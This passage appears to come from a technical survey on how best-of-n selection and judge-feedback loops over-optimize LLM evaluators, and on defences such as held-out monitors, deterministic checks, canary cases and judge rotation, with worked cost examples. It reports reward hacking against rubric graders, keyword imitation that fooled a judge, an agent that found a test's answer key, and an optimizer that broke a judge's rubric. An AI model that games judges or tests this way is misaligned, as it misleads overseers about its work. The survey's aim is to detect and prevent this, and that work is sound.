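The loop stops after round 3 and returns the answers from round 2. Their held-out score is 0.1 below the peak but 0.5 above the round 6 score, although the loop judge's score rises throughout. The initial difference of 0.8 between the judges does not count, because the held-out judge was stricter from the start.

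*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* uses a simpler alarm, which goes off when the score on the optimized cases rises but the held-out score does not. Here it would go off in round 4. It needs no threshold, but chance can easily set it off. In most of the paper's tests, the held-out set had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the held-out score by 12 to 25 points.

The deployer should also check that the threshold exceeds the noise. If the gap's growth varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.15, so a threshold of 0.5 rarely causes a false alarm. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.3, and chance alone would trigger a stop in about 5 percent of rounds.

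A growing gap between the judges' scores doesn't show which judge is wrong, so someone should read the answers on which the scores differ most. If the loop is exploiting its judge, the deployer can limit live requests to two rounds and keep the held-out judge only as a monitor. If the deployer instead keeps redesigning the loop until the gap no longer triggers the alarm, the held-out judge is no longer independent and needs replacing.

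### What a reference panel revealed

The most detailed evidence for this kind of monitoring comes from training, where the model's weights do change. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to write medical and scientific answers that meet a checklist of criteria. A single grader supplied the reward. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the criteria, but its verdicts never influenced training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent of both.

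Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Results on a separate medical benchmark supported the panel's judgments. With the weak grader, the model's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end.

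The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types were nearly the same. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. A better judge from another company may therefore make the same mistakes, but less often, so it is still useful as a monitor.

The panel also missed some problems. Even after training with the strong grader, judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A monitor that uses the loop judge's rubric can't detect problems the rubric leaves out, so it should also judge overall quality without that rubric.

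The method also works with a fixed model, since it needs only outputs and scores. The percentages don't apply, however, because training can move the output much further than a modest best-of-n search and builds up habits over many prompts. A fixed model can build up these habits only through stored text, such as rewritten instructions or an agent's notes.

### Do gains with one judge carry over to another?

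Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, studied rewritten instructions of this kind using four base models that answered open questions from Swiss law exams. An optimizer revised each model's instructions over six rounds, using comments from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows gains over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

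| Base model | Tuned on lenient judge: lenient score | Strict score | Tuned on strict judge: strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

The gains transferred unevenly, but every one carried over at least in part to the other judge, so the optimizer did not merely exploit one judge. For three of the four models, tuning on the lenient judge raised the strict judge's score more than tuning on the strict judge did. The strict judge's comments led to narrow prohibitions, some naming particular articles of law, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structure.

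The study compared only two judges, so the pattern may reflect other differences between them. No people graded the answers, and the two judges may share errors. The study also doesn't show that a lenient judge is safe to use in the loop. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader was also too generous, and the model exploited it heavily over long training. Six rounds of rewriting apply much less optimization pressure.

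Because transfer is uneven, the gap that a monitor should treat as normal depends on which judge is in the loop. For two of the models tuned on the lenient judge, the gain was larger on the held-out judge than on the lenient one. A deployer who swaps the judges' roles therefore has to set the threshold again.

### Gates and deterministic checks

Requiring a judge to approve each revision before the next one starts can stop revisions from making an answer worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), the results with this check were no better than without it after one or two rounds, but in longer loops they won up to 72.5 percent of comparisons. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that the two judges share.

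A test against real outcomes was less favourable. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed a web page to raise its conversion (the share of visitors who take the desired action). The agent approved every harmful change when judging its own work. A stronger judge approved only 40 percent of them, but it also rejected 37.5 percent of the helpful ones, and 44 percent of the changes it approved were harmful. These percentages fit a sample of just 18 changes, 10 of them harmful, in which case screening by the stronger judge lowered the harmful share only from 56 to 44 percent. The judge could read the whole page but had no data on what makes visitors act.

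*Deterministic checks* are fixed rules in code, such as a test of the output format or a limit on the size of an edit, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the keyword imitation mentioned in the previous section raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent without any real improvement. The paper's remedy is to let a failed deterministic check overrule the judge's approval, but never the reverse.

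Over about fifty rounds of optimization, the automatic checks in that system blocked 13 changes. Three would have told the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. Six had passed the Teacher's review but lowered the pass rate when the system reran its test cases, in one instance from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

The system also uses *canary cases*, which are test cases whose expected answer no honest analysis would produce. A perfect score therefore suggests that the agent has found the answer key. One agent found the key and passed all 47 cases before the paper's author, Vansh Wahi, sealed off the test environment. It passed 68.1 percent afterward.

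Many such checks need almost no resources. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, caps a judge's score at 0.2 if the response shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved. A deployer with reference answers for a sample can also measure accuracy directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) measured it for a loop in which a judge without reference answers guided table transcription. On one dataset, accuracy improved for 25 tables, stayed the same for 34 and fell for 40.

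Fixed rules also have errors that a search can exploit. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken version. Unreadable output should therefore count as a failure.

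### What rotation can and cannot do

No published work seems to test whether rotating judges reduces over-optimization at inference time. *AgentTune* draws a judge prompt at random for each call so that a model in training can't adapt to a single prompt, but the judge itself stays the same.

The closest evidence on rotating judges concerns benchmarks. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and grade one another's answers. They compared ways of allocating five judge calls per question, and measured how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's top choice.

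| Use of the five calls | Different model on top |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Five answers, judges in a fixed cycle | 20% |

A fixed cycle works best because every judge appears equally often, so lenient and strict judges cancel out. It also helps that every call grades a new answer. But nothing in this experiment was searching for the judges' errors, and errors that all five share remain in the ranking. Hu and Tang tried something similar inside a loop by drawing new selection items every round. This did not raise the final gain, though they tested only one setting with three runs.

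When best-of-n rotates judges from request to request, a single judge still scores each pool of candidates, so the search is no weaker. Average true quality is the average of what each judge would achieve alone, so a deployer who knows which judge is best should use that one. Rotation does spread the risk, because a flaw in one of three judges affects a third of requests instead of possibly all of them.

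Rotation helps more in feedback loops. Suppose one judge overrates lists, another length and a third confident wording, and all three overrate polish. Over six rounds, a single judge would push the text towards its own bias six times. With rotation, each of these separate biases affects two rounds, and the other judges may undo some of the effect, but all six rounds still reward polish. The benefit therefore depends on how much the judges' errors differ, as it does when a deployer averages their scores.

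The same judge has to score everything the system compares. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen's answers averaged 6.0 with Claude as the judge and 8.4 with Llama. If each candidate in a pool had a different judge, the candidate with the most lenient judge would often win. In a loop that keeps the best version so far, each new judge should score both the old version and the new one, which doubles the number of judge calls.

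Rotation can also make the guidance inconsistent. In the legal study, instructions tuned on the strict judge told the model to leave out facts that the question did not mention, while those tuned on the lenient judge gave it more freedom. A model scored by such judges in turn may add material in one round and delete it in the next.

### Calls and upkeep

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests with best-of-16, which takes 160,000 calls to the loop judge. A monitor that scores the winner and one unselected response on 5 percent of requests adds 1,000 calls. A gate adds at least 10,000, plus any retries. Rotating judges between requests adds no calls, but each judge needs its own prompt and its own comparison with human ratings. *FIGS* (2026), a test for flattery in long conversations, warns that judge prompts developed for one model may agree less well with people when another model uses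 them. Its main judge is an open-weight model, because a commercial provider can change or withdraw a model without notice.

A judge can become less accurate even if the model stays the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this *judge drift* and attribute it to changes in users' behaviour, company policy or the mix of cases. In their tests on customer-service conversations, rewriting the judge's prompt using recent human ratings could restore lost agreement. No single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The tests also assumed a human rating for every conversation, which few deployers have.

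Drift can look like exploitation, since both widen the gap between two judges. The log from the set-up procedure helps tell them apart. If a judge's scores change on stored responses, the judge has changed. If the gap also grows for new responses that no judge selected, the requests have probably changed. If it grows only for selected or revised responses, the likely cause is over-optimization. After any change to a judge or its prompt, the deployer has to measure the starting gap again.

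## Comparing the costs and choosing a combination

Most studies compare one measure with plain best-of-n, and each uses its own base model, evaluator and task, so their results are hard to compare. Two experiments from November 2026 tested several measures on the same errors. Both used simulated robots, so the researchers could check the true result of every action.

### A robot with a faulty evaluator

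In the robot-control study mentioned earlier (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the base model turned camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed n short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted five steps of each sequence and scored it for safety and task progress, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest average score.

The experiment covered 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty), with ten attempts per case and up to 75 candidates. The researchers built three errors into the evaluator's simulator. One randomly shifted the predicted positions of objects, typically by about 10 centimetres. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

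The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed the task without breaking a safety rule, followed by the percentage that broke one. For a single random candidate, these were 43.8% and 10.3%.

| Evaluator's error | Plain best-of-75 | Soft selection, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 |
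| None | 49.8 / 4.5 | not tested |

Soft selection gave about 4 points of protection against the two arm errors and little against position noise. The 4 points are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and the researchers picked the best of four values of λ using the same cases. Soft selection with the arm errors even did better than plain selection with an accurate simulator. This is possible because an accurate simulator still predicts only five steps ahead, so its score remains a proxy.

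On average, 75 candidates were still better than one, even with a faulty evaluator. The clear losses were in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, when the arm was too strong, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75.

The researchers also fitted new weights for the safety and progress scores, as SLOP does. With the new weights, soft selection at n = 75 succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts in that group of tasks, instead of 34. Over the 57 cases not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3 to 53.9 percent with the arm too strong, and fell from 54.2 to 48.8 percent with the arm too weak. Each of these fits used only 90 decisions from three cases. With position noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, and violations rose slightly.

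### Unsafe actions that the evaluator predicts to be safe

The robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The evaluator may predict the violation but give the action such a high progress score that the robot chooses it anyway. A filter that removes every action with a predicted violation prevents this. The evaluator may also fail to predict the violation, in which case the filter does not remove the action.

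The researchers applied such a filter to saved decisions from 40 of the cases with position noise. It let the robot choose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions in which the filter chose nothing with 5 candidates because all of them had predicted violations.

If two actions have identical predictions and only one of them hits a person's hand, a rule that uses only the evaluator's predictions has to treat them alike. Soft selection may pick the harmful one less often, but ruling it out requires other information, such as a second simulator with different errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for training, where audits of correctness can supply the missing information.

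### Five measures in five settings

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner that proposes 256 sequences of actions, scores them with a reward model trained on preferences, and carries out their weighted average. The proposals are variations on a policy copied from recorded behaviour. The table shows the true return, where higher is better. Cheetah and hopper are walking tasks with crowd-sourced labels, and the other tasks use a robot arm.

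| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, artificial labels | Drawer, human labels | Sliding plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights, mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Mean minus standard deviation of five scorers | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
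| Chi-squared weights, automatic strength | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Chi-squared weights, strength set from 100 labelled pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

No method was best in every setting. The penalty for disagreement helped most on the drawer task with artificial labels. Bakshi and Bose think the search there reached states that the scorers overrated by different amounts. The last method was the safest on the arm tasks, but mainly because it searched very little, and with human labels it did not search at all.

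That method sets its strength with a simple audit. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer orders a share c of the pairs in the same way, its correlation with true quality is roughly

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

The spread of the scorer's errors, σ, is then about √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. The method sets β so that β·s = σ, where s is the standard deviation of t, the factor by which selection makes each candidate more likely. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, this gives β = 0.2 for a scorer that orders 74 percent of pairs correctly. If c is 50 percent or less, no selection rule can guarantee a gain, and the method leaves the proposals unweighted.

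The pairs have to come from the search itself. The scorer trained on human labels agreed with 97 percent of held-out comparisons, yet hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. It also matters who ranks the pairs, and most of the tests ranked them by true return, which a deployer can't do. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the person whose labels had trained the scorer ranked the pairs, and in all 10 when a second person did. An audit by the scorer's own labeller can miss errors that the labeller and the scorer share.

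### What each measure needs

In the table, n is the number of candidates, m the number of evaluators and K the number of repeated scorings. The last column gives protection and capability loss in percentage points, where a study measured them. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the measures.

| Measure | Samples | Evaluator calls | Quality labels | Log-probabilities | Settings | Typical failure | Protection / capability loss |
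|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Fewer | Fewer | Audit set | No | n | One cap for easy and hard prompts | 9.2 in six failures / – |
| Early stopping for each prompt | 32 to n | 32 to n | None | No | Maximum n | Wrong answers score higher on average | 4.3 / 8 on declining problems |
| Soft selection, best-of-Poisson | n (Poisson: varies) | Same | Audit set | No | λ or μ | Score misleading throughout | 9.2 in the same six failures; 1.3 to 4.4 with the robot / – |
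| Similarity penalty | n | n, plus embeddings | For tuning | No | β | Rejects rare correct answers | – |
| Likelihood penalty | n | n | For tuning | Yes | β | Favours short, bland answers | – |
| Chi-squared rule | n | n | For tuning | No | β | Too cautious with a good evaluator | 6.5 with a weak reward model, −0.7 with a strong one / – |
| Caution | n | About 2n | For tuning | No, but needs the reward model's layers | Penalty weight | Rejects unusual good answers | 9.6 / none on school mathematics; 9.3 / 6.3 on puzzles |
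| Best-of-Tails | n | n | For tuning | No | λ, κ₀, K | Bad answers rank first | – |
| Guided decoding with a divergence limit | One response, many partial candidates | One per partial candidate | For tuning | For single tokens | β, block length | Wrong scores for unfinished text | – |
| Several evaluators | n | mn | None for a plain mean | No | Members, merging rule | Shared errors | – |
| Fitted weights (SLOP) | n | mn | Audit set | For language-model experts | m weights | Base model or task changes | – |
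| Repeated scoring by one judge | n | Kn | None | For average grades | K, criteria | Same bias every time | – |
| Cap on feedback rounds | One per round | One per round | Every version | No | Rounds | One cap for all prompts | – |
| Stopping at a trusted check | Until one passes | One check per version | None | No | Maximum rounds | Incomplete or wrong tests | – |
| Stopping when quality is likely to fall | One per round | Up to 8 per round | Up to 300 pairs | No | Repair and damage rates | Judge can't tell right from wrong | 60.6 in a stress test / 3.0 in a favourable one |
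| Held-out monitor | None | A few percent of requests | To check the judge | No | Gap that stops the loop | Shares errors with the loop judge | – |
| Gate | Retries | One per attempt | To check the judge | No | Pass mark | Retries find its errors | – |
| Rotating judges | None | None extra | To check each judge | No | Order | Shared errors | – |

For the rule that stops revision when quality is likely to fall, the comparison is with five forced feedback rounds instead of plain best-of-n.

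### Measures that overlap and measures that combine well

Caps, soft selection, best-of-Poisson and the chi-squared rule all limit how far selection moves the output from the base model, so a deployer rarely needs more than one of them. Bakshi and Bose found similar true returns when exponential and chi-squared weights moved the planner's output equally far. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, adding one of these rules to caution did not make selection noticeably more stable.

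The rules for merging several evaluators' scores overlap too. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula,

merged score = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where the average covers the evaluators' scores r for one response. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the merged score is 0.70 with a very large β, 0.50 at β = 0.2 and 0.30 as β approaches zero. Choosing among these rules therefore amounts to choosing a degree of caution, and it adds no information.

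Measures combine well when they draw on different information. The best evidence comes from *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A single attempt solved 34.4 percent of the issues. Choosing patches with a learned score levelled off at 42 to 43 percent, as did choosing them with tests written by another model. Using both reached 51 percent. The tests often could not separate good patches from bad ones, while the learned score was influenced by style and the agent's written reasoning, so each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses.

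Stronger base models have less room to improve. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) started from a model that already solved 75.47 percent of the same benchmark. Checking 3.43 percent of the agent's steps before execution raised this to 77.20 percent and added 9 percent to the total cost.

### A worked example: a coding assistant

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company's assistant writes 64 patches for each request, picks the one with the highest learned score and revises it five times using a judge's comments. A patch costs $0.05, a learned score $0.002 and a judge's comment $0.02.

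The company starts with an audit. It takes 400 issues that its developers have already fixed and has the assistant write 64 patches for each. It labels the patches by running the developers' own tests, which the assistant never sees. Engineers who did not label the evaluator's training data also read 200 of the patches, because a patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable. The selected patch is correct 48 percent of the time with 1 candidate, 57 percent with 4, 60 percent with 16 and 55 percent with 64. The five revisions then lower that last figure to 50 percent.

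The company caps the number of candidates at n = 16, a value it chooses on half of the issues and checks on the other half. With 200 issues, a 5-point difference could be chance, but the cap also cuts generation compute by three-quarters. Soft selection over 64 patches might protect equally well, but it would not save any of that compute.

**Adding tests** uses a second model, which writes them from the issue's description for each request. Of the correct patches, 90 percent pass, as do 30 percent of the wrong ones. The system tests the highest-scoring patch and returns it if it passes. Otherwise it tests the runner-up, which is correct in 30 percent of these harder cases. If both fail, the system has no patch to return yet.

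The system revises only when both patches have failed. It bases the revisions on the test results and stops after two rounds. This rescues a fifth of the remaining requests, and three-quarters of the rescued patches are correct.

| System | Correct | Wrong | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, five revisions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best of 64, no revisions | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Best of 16 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
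| Best of 16 with tests | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| The same, up to two revisions | 66% | 20% | 14% |

The tests add only 3 points of correct patches, but they halve the number of wrong ones. This benefit depends on the tests and the learned score making different errors. If the tests accepted 60 percent of wrong patches, perhaps because their author misread the issue the same way the assistant did, the fourth row would be 60 percent correct, 33 percent wrong and 7 percent without a patch.

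A judge from another company scores the final patch and one unselected patch for 5 percent of requests, at $0.10 each. The system never receives these scores. If the gap between the learned score and this judge's score grows, the company repeats the audit.

*LatentSift* (2026), a method for choosing among patches, counts the tokens that language models use to score patches and write tests. A deployer should add the cost of generating the patches, the largest item here. The table covers 10,000 requests.

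| Item | Original system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first patches | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Learned scores | $1,280 | $320 |
| Writing tests, $0.10 per request | – | $1,000 |
| Testing selected patches, $0.01 each | – | $134 |
| Revisions, including comments or tests | $3,500 | at most $212 |
| Held-out judge | – | $100 |
| **Total** | **$36,780** | **$9,766** |

The audit adds a one-time cost of $5,747, including $4,000 for the engineers' reading. Even with the audit, the first 10,000 requests cost less than half as much as before. If accuracy had kept rising up to 64 patches, most of this saving would disappear, and the company would be paying extra for tests and monitoring.

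Testing may take far more resources in practice. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running tests can require a separate environment for each task. A judge that compares patches in pairs needs neither these environments nor a consistent scoring scale, but it takes more calls than scoring each patch once, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

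### When to buy a better evaluator or take a single sample

The evaluator is worth improving when good candidates exist but the score fails to find them. In R2E-Gym, at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4 percent of issues, but even the combined method failed to select a correct patch for about a fifth of those issues. In Bakshi and Bose's test of best-of-n, choosing among 16 or more actions with a reward model trained on 500 labelled pairs did worse than taking one at random. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a random action at every n.

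The source of the labels can matter as much as their number. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose spent half of the 500 labels on behaviour the planner produced while searching. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised it to 975, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels. A deployer who trains a reward model should therefore label some responses that won earlier searches.

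When the evaluator accepts many wrong answers, a single sample from a stronger base model can be a better use of the budget than many samples from a weaker one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs, no number of attempts will make the weaker model as accurate.

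In the worked example, about 77 percent of the patches that pass the tests before any revision are correct. A stronger model that solved 80 percent of the issues on the first attempt would do better. At $0.50 per patch, it would cost $5,000 for 10,000 requests, about half as much as the new system.

Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even when computing was free, because problems that need many attempts are harder and a pass on them is more likely to be false. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero. They used models from 2023 and 2024 and tests written by people, so a deployer has to measure the rate of false passes for its own system.

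If the audit shows that the score ranks candidates no better than chance, and no better evaluator is available, the deployer should take one sample. In the example, generating one patch per request costs $500 for 10,000 requests and is correct 48 percent of the time, only 2 percentage points less than the original system, which costs $36,780.
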